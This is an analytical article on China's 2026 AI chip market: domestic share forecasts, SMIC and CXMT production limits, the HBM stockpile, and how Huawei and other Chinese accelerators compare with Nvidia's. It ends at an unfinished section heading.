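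Some of the measures support a 90% share more than others. The procurement list mainly affects the state sector. The rule on state-funded data centres would raise the Chinese share of those projects to 100% if companies obey it, but it doesn't cover data centres that ByteDance or Tencent build with their own money. The $294 billion plan runs for five years and allows up to 20% foreign technology, so a market that followed it exactly could have a Chinese share well below 90%. The approval of individual H200 purchases matters most for the 2026 figure because it applies to the private companies that buy the most chips.

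### Beijing's choice between chipmakers and AI companies

China's chipmakers and its AI companies want different things from the government. Huawei and Cambricon benefit when customers can't buy Nvidia chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek need as much computing power as they can get, and their American competitors can buy Nvidia chips without restriction. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

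The policy that The Information described in July is a compromise. It gives companies a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest and Nvidia's software helps most, and reserves inference for Chinese suppliers. Inference is also easier to move to a different chip, because a company has to adapt only the code that runs a finished model. If Beijing approved fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, it could relieve the most serious shortage without giving Nvidia much of the market.

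The price of H200 servers gives some idea of what Beijing's import restrictions cost the AI companies. The unofficial price tripled in a year, from about 2 million yuan to more than 6 million. A buyer now pays an extra half a million yuan per chip, or about $77,000, nearly three times Nvidia's planned price for the chip. The restrictions must account for a large part of the increase, since hundreds of thousands of H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, but demand for computing power also rose everywhere during the year.

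Smugglers can also earn more per server when both governments tighten limits on legal sales, because prices rise. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Sales of smuggled servers don't appear in Nvidia's licensed revenue.

### Whether export controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Huang has long argued that the US controls harm the United States. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, as Technopolis News reported. If Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, they buy from Huawei instead, and in a few years those sales allow Huawei to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang had an obvious interest in the argument, since Nvidia would have earned billions from a more open market, but it is reasonable.

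The opposing view is that the chips are worth more to China than the Chinese market is to Nvidia. Mast said at a hearing in January that if Nvidia could sell freely to China, the country "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". According to Nextgov, the expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they agreed that more American chips would help its AI companies and military. In April, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in a statement that export controls had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They had just come from a briefing by the CIA and other agencies, but it was classified, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind the statement.

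Both sides can cite what happened to the H200. When Washington lifted its controls on the chip, Beijing blocked it, and Nvidia did not regain a large part of its Chinese sales. This suggests that, at least by 2026, Washington could not restore Nvidia's position simply by relaxing its rules.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before Washington restricted them in 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, already set targets for domestic semiconductors. Huang's defenders could argue that the controls had already created the distrust that now keeps the H200 out, since Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing good reason not to let Chinese companies depend on the next American chip. The controls probably sped up a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway, but there is no good way to measure by how much.

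Keeping foreign chips out seems to have given Chinese chipmakers few additional sales in 2026. TrendForce's August forecast included fewer foreign chips than its December forecast, and Chinese companies replaced only about nine of every 35 removed, though the two forecasts may cover slightly different markets. Chinese chipmakers may have gained more from higher prices, and from customers who had no choice but to adapt their code to Chinese chips.

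The longer-term effect of keeping foreign chips out of China depends on whether Huawei and its Chinese competitors can expand production. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to restrict China's chip factories as well as chip sales to China. In April 2026 his committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to limit China's access to chipmaking machines and parts. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips", he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), and he expected that to remain true for years. If he is right, China will lose the computing power of most foreign chips that either government keeps out; otherwise, Huawei and its Chinese competitors will increasingly get those orders.

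## Whether Chinese factories can make enough chips

An accelerator needs processors, memory and a package that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits output. In 2026 Chinese factories could probably supply the processors for about two million accelerators, but the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only a few hundred thousand. Huawei made up much of the difference with stockpiled Korean memory and a slower type of memory. The resulting output is enough to take about 90% of a market that few foreign chips reach, but much less than Chinese customers want to buy.

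### From wafer to accelerator

A foundry builds up circuits in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine details in a single exposure. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses the previous generation and exposes the finest layers several times. This slows production, raises costs and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process, the successor to N+2, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's coming Rubin chips fits twice as many.

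Tiny defects fall at random across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In the simplest model, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

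This probably explains why Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has smaller processor dies than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of them. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. At the phone chip's defect density, about 35% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones. A wafer also has room for about 143 of the smaller dies but only 80 of the larger, so SMIC would get about 50 working dies from each wafer instead of 14.

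Memory makers produce HBM by thinning ordinary memory dies and stacking eight or twelve of them with vertical copper connections. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks next to the processors on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A failure at this stage wastes good processors and memory. Epoch AI assumes about 80% of Huawei's packages have worked.

It is unclear how much packaging limits Chinese output. TrendForce has described China's access to packaging as severely constrained, and its packaging industry as maturing. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for decades. JCET showed a packaging design for HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at a trade fair in 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But nobody seems to have published how many large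 packages Chinese plants can make.

### How many advanced wafers China can process

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited sources who put China's output below 20,000 wafers a month and its target at 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

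The two estimates may not cover the same production lines. Tom's Hardware gives a combined capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all production at 22 nanometres and finer, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Patel and colleagues give about the same capacity for 7-nanometre chips alone, so they may have included lines that currently make less advanced chips. Nikkei's sources may also have been describing actual output, while Patel and colleagues were describing how much the installed machines could produce.

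Other factories are starting to add capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly begun making 7-nanometre-class chips, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear. Patel and colleagues cited reports that factories linked to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC by 2026, but this does not seem to have happened. In July 2026, Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* still described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

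SMIC is expanding, but it has to wait for equipment. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said on 13 November that some orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A machine ordered in November 2026 with that lead time would arrive after the latest date for Nikkei's target of 100,000 wafers. SMIC could still meet the target if it already owns most of the machines it needs, and Patel and colleagues report that it stockpiled a considerable number before new controls took effect.

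The yields on these lines are low. In a 2025 report, Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield for AI processors to reach 30% by the end of that year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's chips. That figure counts dies that work but miss their target speed or voltage as failures, though Cambricon could sell some of them in weaker products.

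### The stockpile of foreign parts

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended on parts from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, while CSIS estimates more than 2 million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months. The US rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Huawei to build another stockpile through foreign design firms.

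Most of the stock of memory came from Samsung. The US government announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

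Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory used to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, at 128 gigabytes each. With a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would have used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would supply about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

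Smuggled memory adds to this, but the estimate is much weaker, and Epoch AI itself calls it highly speculative. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their monthly revenue, and analysts suspect that some sharp increases came from sales of restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI counts revenue above normal levels as sales of smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. By this method, using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, for a total of 430,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile that year.

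### Chinese memory

#### CXMT

The Chinese company most likely to replace Samsung as a supplier of HBM is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan, about $8.6 billion, when it listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026. It already makes ordinary memory in large quantities but has had more difficulty with HBM. Wccftech reports that CXMT delayed HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of 2026.

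In September, The Investor relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E and that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing it. The same report put CXMT three to five years behind the leading producers. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT would start production even though as little as 20% of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and says production will start within two months. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 70%, it would get 2.8 times as much HBM from the same wafers.

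Forecasts of CXMT's output assume very fast expansion. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects the company to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Reaching 30,000 would put about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity into HBM. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean report that puts the share at about 20%.

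Epoch AI calculates from these wafer figures that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would provide enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026. That estimate now looks high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

#### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with Huawei-branded memory but has not named the memory's manufacturer. One of the chip's two versions, the 950PR, has 128 gigabytes of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, about half the speed of the 910C's memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR rather than HBM. LPDDR is cheaper, and CXMT can make it in large quantities. One reason for Epoch AI's view is a purported photograph of the chip, which shows the memory too far from the processors to be HBM. Huawei designed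 the 950PR for prefill, the phase of inference that depends least on fast memory.

The 950DT uses the same processors and has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which requires modern HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 of them in 2026, 240,000 with Chinese memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory. An article reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki gives a production goal of about 100,000. The lower number seems more likely for 2026 because Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter and Chinese HBM is scarce.

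### Calculating the output

Processors and memory each set a limit on production:

processor limit = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

memory limit = memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

Output can't exceed the lower limit, and packaging failures reduce it further.

Suppose China processes 20,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, the top of Nikkei's range, and half of them go to accelerators. That share is a guess, and the rest would go to phone processors and other chips made on the same lines. Accelerators would then get 120,000 wafers over the year. At 143 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, those wafers would provide about 5.1 million working dies. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for 2.6 million accelerators, or 2.1 million after a 20% loss in packaging.

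Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei has enough HBM for 750,000 accelerators (430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs). Epoch AI also assumes that other Chinese designers get a fifth of the foreign HBM and a quarter of CXMT's. If those designers used up their stocks at Huawei's pace and put as much memory in each chip as Huawei does, they would have enough for about 200,000 more. Memory would then limit China to about 950,000 accelerators with HBM, after packaging losses.

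So Chinese companies could make about 950,000 accelerators with HBM and use the remaining processors to make about 1.1 million with slower memory. The table changes one input at a time and assumes that slower memory is plentiful.

| Assumption for 2026 | Accelerators with HBM | All accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 million | 2.1 million |
| Processor yield of 20% | 0.95 million | 1.4 million |
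| Processor yield of 40% | 0.95 million | 2.7 million |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 1.26 million | 2.1 million |
| No Chinese HBM | 0.64 million | 2.1 million |
| 60,000 advanced wafers a month | 0.95 million | 6.2 million |

The number of accelerators China can make depends on SMIC's yield, and the supply of HBM determines how many of them are good at work that needs fast memory. Doubling the supply of Chinese HBM wouldn't increase the total, because SMIC would still make the same number of processors, but it would let Huawei turn more of them into 950DTs instead of 950PRs.

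The figure in the last row is far higher than any published count of Chinese accelerators. If Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC's capacity, either most of it must go to other products, or SMIC must be making more processors than there is memory for. They expected the second to happen in 2025.

IDC counted about 1.29 million Chinese accelerators in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for the year would be about 2.6 million, more than the 2.1 million in the starting case. The extra chips could contain TSMC dies from the stockpile or be simpler products with one small die each. SMIC may also devote more wafers to accelerators than the calculation assumes.

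Memory supply gives some reason to think many of the chips are simpler. Huawei shipped about 560,000 accelerators in the half, so the other Chinese companies shipped about 730,000. If those companies had a fifth of the original stockpile, they had 2.6 million HBM stacks, enough for 650,000 accelerators with only four stacks each. They would have had to spread that supply over more than two years. Unless they had sources of HBM that Epoch AI missed, a large part of the 730,000 probably used cheaper memory. IDC counts such chips, but TrendForce may not consider them high-end.

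### What the production forecasts count

| Source | Date | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Huawei's Ascend chips | 805,000 | Below 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | Chinese high-end cloud accelerators | About 900,000 | 2.123 million |
| JPMorgan | 2026 | Chinese AI chips | About 1 million | Not given |
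| Deutsche Bank's expert | July 2026 | Probably all accelerators sold in China | About 4 million | 5 million |

DIGITIMES's forecast of 136% growth implies about 900,000 Chinese high-end accelerators in 2025, little more than half of the 1.65 million Chinese cards in IDC's count. DIGITIMES probably leaves out many of the cheaper cards. It also puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13%, which implies a world market of about 16 million accelerators. It says low yields, an unstable supply of HBM and the dominance of CUDA are holding Chinese vendors back.

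If TrendForce's growth rate of 83% starts from the same 900,000, it implies about 1.65 million Chinese high-end accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates give a similar total of 1.7 million, which is the 950,000 accelerators with HBM plus the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to ship.

#### The 5 million estimate

In the summer, ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reported a much higher number from an expert on a Deutsche Bank call, who said that "Chinese domestic chip shipments" had reached around 4 million in 2025 and could rise to 5 million in 2026. The expert also expected the domestic share to rise from around 40% to more than 50%.

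The expert's figures for 2025 almost match IDC's for the whole Chinese market, so the expert was probably describing all accelerators sold in China, including Nvidia's. If so, Chinese companies would supply a little over 2.5 million of the 5 million, up from about 1.6 million. That would agree fairly well with IDC's count for the first half of 2026, but the Chinese share, just over 50%, would be far below TrendForce's forecast of 90%.

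Digital Citizen's *China's Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* instead takes the number to cover all kinds of chips, including those for networking and consumer electronics. This can't be right, because China makes far more than 5 million ordinary chips a year. But the article sensibly warns against comparing the number with JPMorgan's forecast, in which Chinese AI chips rise from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million by 2028.

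#### SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. They thought SMIC could supply the processors for more than 5 million 910Cs but that CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the chips. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips without more foreign memory, and concluded that Nvidia and AMD would face almost no competition in China after the stockpile ran out.

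Huawei's output seems to have risen instead. IDC's figures imply about 560,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026, compared with 812,000 in all of 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million for the year. About half of those are 950PRs, which need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models and large-scale inference. They did not expect Huawei to split inference between two chips and put the scarce HBM only in the one that needs it.

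They were closer on the HBM itself. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is near the bottom of their range, but it relies on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so it isn't independent support. News about CXMT from October and November suggests even their low forecast for Chinese HBM may have been too optimistic.

### Whether the 90% comes from a shortage

The Chinese share rises when Chinese companies sell more chips, but also when fewer foreign chips arrive, so a 90% share could be a sign of a chip shortage. IDC's half-yearly figures show how much of the recent rise came from each cause. The table assumes that AMD sold 80,000 accelerators in each half of 2025.

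| IDC's count, in millions | Chinese | Foreign | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 1.90 | 32% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 49% |
| First half of 2026 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 2.01 | 64% |

Over the whole year, Chinese shipments roughly doubled. That growth alone would have raised the Chinese share from 32% to 50%, and the fall in foreign shipments added another 14 points. But in the most recent six months, about two thirds of the 15-point rise in the Chinese share came from the loss of foreign chips, and the total market shrank by about 5%. So the critic is wrong about 2025, when Chinese production grew quickly, but mostly right about early 2026.

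If Chinese companies make 1.7 million high-end accelerators in 2026 and about 180,000 foreign ones arrive legally, half of them H200s and half from AMD, the Chinese share would be 90%. Chinese factories can therefore make enough for TrendForce's forecast to come true, provided that TrendForce counts the 950PR as high-end and leaves out smuggled chips and H20s from old stock. If it counts only accelerators with HBM, the share would be about 84%. Neither share depends on whether customers get as many chips as they want.

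#### Evidence of unmet demand

Rationing is the clearest sign of a shortage of Chinese chips. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a reprint from Nikkei Asia, reports that the central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets. They would have no reason to do this if every designer could order as much as it wanted.

Foundry prices have also risen. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher wafer prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. But most of SMIC's business is in less advanced chips. Zhao attributes the better-than-expected quarter to demand for AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3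 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's results therefore show that the industry is busy but give little information about accelerators.

Zhao also said in November that many customers still lacked computing power and that supply for AI would stay tight through 2027. He was answering a question about whether AI was a bubble, and a foundry executive has an incentive to tell investors that demand is strong. But his date matches the Bernstein forecast that gotodistance relayed.

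The tripled price of H200 servers and the orders for millions of weakened Nvidia cards also suggest unmet demand. They are weaker evidence of a shortage of Chinese chips, because some buyers want Nvidia's products for the software and would pay extra even if Ascends were easy to get. The estimate that SMIC could supply 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 against demand for 4.2 million is more direct evidence. It implies that customers would get about 60% of the Chinese chips they want, but it comes from an unnamed institution.

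How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on CXMT. When the foreign stockpile runs out, Chinese companies will lose the memory for about 540,000 of the 950,000 HBM accelerators in the 2026 estimate. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, CXMT would process nearly four times as many HBM wafers for accelerators finished in 2027 as for those finished in 2026, assuming steady growth and Epoch AI's five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. That would more than replace the stockpile. If CXMT is still processing only a few thousand wafers a month at a yield of 20% to 30%, Chinese companies could make fewer accelerators with HBM in 2027 than in 2026, and most of any growth would have to come from chips like the 950PR.

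## Whether Chinese chips can do the work of Nvidia's

Every accelerator counts equally toward market share, whether or not it can do everything an Nvidia chip can. By December 2026, companies were running some of China's largest language models on chips from Huawei and T-Head at competitive speeds. There is much less evidence that anyone can train the strongest models on them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia.

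### The chips on paper

The table gives speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, because the older chips don't support some of the newer, less precise formats.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,500 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 |
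| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 425 | 112 | 1.4 | under 600 |
| Ascend 950DT, in an eight-chip server | 425 | 96 | 4.0 | up to 1,800, with its share of the server |
| Ascend 950DT, best version | 547 | 144 | 4.0 | – |
| T-Head M890 | about 600 | 144 | – | – |

The figures for Nvidia's chips leave out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed if half of a model's weights are zero. Huawei publishes the figures for the 950DT server. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, took the figures for the other 950 versions from Huawei's documents, and the 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware. Huawei never released chip-level specifications for the older 910B, so *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) relied on a third-party estimate with a margin of 6%.

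The 950s that Huawei sells are often weaker than the one it announced. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), promised a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory and about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The best version reaches that speed, but the chips in the eight-chip server reach 804 trillion and those in Huawei's supernode cabinets 919 trillion, and both have only 96 gigabytes. Lockwood lists versions with 36, 32 and 28 processor cores. Switching off some cores probably lets Huawei sell dies with small defects, which matters when so few dies are perfect.

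In 16-bit arithmetic even the best 950DT is slower than the 910C, because its dies are much smaller. Xu's forecasts suggest that this slows training. He said that a supernode of 8,192 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as one of 384 910Cs. The larger supernode has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 80% as much training work as a 910C. For inference he forecast that it would be 26.5 times as fast, or about 24% faster per chip.

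Industry analysts told ABC News that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". Memory speed is one such measure, since the 950DT's is 83% of the H200's. But the 950DT does 16-bit arithmetic at between 43% and 55% of the H200's speed.

Huawei also claims that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as the H20. This probably refers to 16-bit arithmetic, since the cards' 16-bit speeds are 425 and 148 teraflops. Tom's Hardware treated it as a claim about 4-bit arithmetic and said nobody could verify it, because the H20 doesn't support that format. The advantage in actual use looks smaller. TrendForce relayed a report that the card's 950PR chip generates multimodal content up to 60% faster than the H20. The card also uses about 1.5 times as much power. Its memory is only about a third as fast as the H20's, so it should be much worse at decode.

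T-Head's M890 is harder to judge. Wccftech gives its speed as 600 teraflops and calls that comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times the H20's speed. The A100 reaches about 600 teraflops only with sparsity, and 312 without it. The M890 is about twice as fast as the H20 if T-Head also counted sparsity, and about four times as fast if it didn't.

Cambricon does not seem to have published comparable figures for the Siyuan 590, its most advanced chip on sale. TrendForce estimates that the 590 performs only 15% to 20% better than its predecessor, the Siyuan 290. The next chip, the Siyuan 690, was still in testing when TrendForce wrote. Tom's Hardware thought the 690 could become a credible alternative to older Nvidia designs for some work if it met its targets and SMIC improved its yield.

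All these chips are far behind Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to Rubin and its successor. Huawei has since brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Cooter, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, 2026). It plans for the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, which would make up part of the difference.

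The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar. But the 950DT's price is a guess, and Nvidia can't legally sell the B300 in China.

### Why inference is easier to move than training

The roofline formula divides a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory speed. The result is the number of operations a program must do on each byte before arithmetic speed, rather than memory speed, limits how fast the program runs.

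| Chip | Operations per byte at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|
| H20 | 37 |
| Ascend 950DT, in an eight-chip server | 106 |
| H200 | 206 |
| Ascend 910C | 250 |
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 304 |
| B300 | 312 |

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does about two operations with it for each user, so decode does about one operation per byte for each simultaneous user. With 32 users, memory bandwidth limits every chip in the table, and a 950DT should generate text as fast as an H20 and 83% as fast as an H200. Training does hundreds or thousands of operations per byte, and a 950DT is about three times as fast as an H20 at it but only 43% as fast as an H200.

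Experts disagree about the H20 because they judge it on different measures. ChinaTalk focused on memory speed and considered it arguably better than the H100 for inference. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* focused mostly on arithmetic. It judged the H20 "not very good for much" and rated the 910C level with the H800 in raw arithmetic.

Running and training a model both depend on links between chips, but training requires linking many more of them. A company can run a model as many separate copies, each on a few dozen chips, and the copies never need to communicate. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results at every step. The more chips are used, the more time their processors spend waiting for data, according to Epoch AI.

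Training is also more vulnerable to chip failures than inference is. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a training run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four and a half hours, and each one can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved state. If the company used 20,000 chips because each was half as fast, a failure would come about every two hours. When a chip fails during inference, only one copy of the model stops, and the operator can send its users to another.

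Finally, software mistakes are easier to find in inference than in training. An engineer can give the same prompt to the Nvidia and Ascend versions of a finished model and compare the answers. In training, a small numerical error may do no visible harm for weeks and then ruin the model, and the engineer has no correct result to check against.

### CUDA, CANN and the cost of porting code

Nvidia's CUDA consists of a programming language, tools, and a large collection of routines called kernels, which carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these kernels for them, so they never write their own.

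Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, first released in 2018. For common operations, the AI framework can call CANN's kernels instead of Nvidia's, and the developer may have to change very little. Custom code takes more work. Leading AI companies write their own kernels to get more speed out of Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to rewrite these for the Ascend, which uses separate cores for matrices and vectors, then tune them and check their results. How well they do this can greatly affect speed. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change the speed of the same hardware by more than a factor of ten.

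Xu said that Huawei's AI teams worked from January to the end of April 2025 so that its 910B and 910C chips could keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models. This work was for inference alone, since the models were already finished.

The cost of porting a model hardly depends on how many chips a customer buys. If porting takes 50 engineers four months, and each engineer costs $150,000 a year, the total is $2.5 million. That adds about 1% to the bill for a company buying 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, but 25% for one buying 500. Large internet companies can therefore afford to switch much more easily than small ones, unless someone else has already ported the model the small company wants.

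Huawei has tried to make its chips easier for developers to adopt. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and the 950 supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has also contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. But in the spring of 2026, developers still considered CANN much less usable and mature than CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

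Epoch AI thinks that CANN could become competitive if Chinese AI companies push it as hard as leading AI companies pushed CUDA, and a shortage of chips gives them good reason to. But Epoch AI found that they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

### How supernodes make up for weaker chips

The computing power of a group of chips is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and by the fraction of that speed actually used. Huawei can't make each chip much faster while SMIC lacks better machines, so it has used more chips, which Tom's Hardware calls a "brute force approach".

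The CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the results. The next table lists speeds in PFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations per second).

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
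| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Total memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 560 | about 145 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per PFLOPS | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Huawei's system has about five times as many chips as Nvidia's. Each chip is almost a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, so the whole system is 1.7 times as fast. It uses nearly four times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same work.

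The CloudMatrix384's extra electricity costs little compared with the machine itself. Nvidia racks would need about 240 kilowatts to match its speed, 320 fewer than Huawei's machine. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 320 kilowatts cost around $220,000 a year, less than 3% of the $8.2 million that Lockwood gives as the CloudMatrix384's price. The bigger problem for China is that this approach uses up many more processors and much more memory, which are both scarce.

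Huawei's links between chips are competitive with Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only about 0.1 to chips in other racks. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, each chip can send 0.4 terabytes a second to any of the other 383. Nvidia's links are faster for a job that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei's may be for one that needs several hundred.

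Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which suits large supernodes. The model's weights form many groups, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Operators can put different experts on different chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer weights. The chips exchange many messages, but most are small, so modest links are less of a handicap.

#### The Atlas 950

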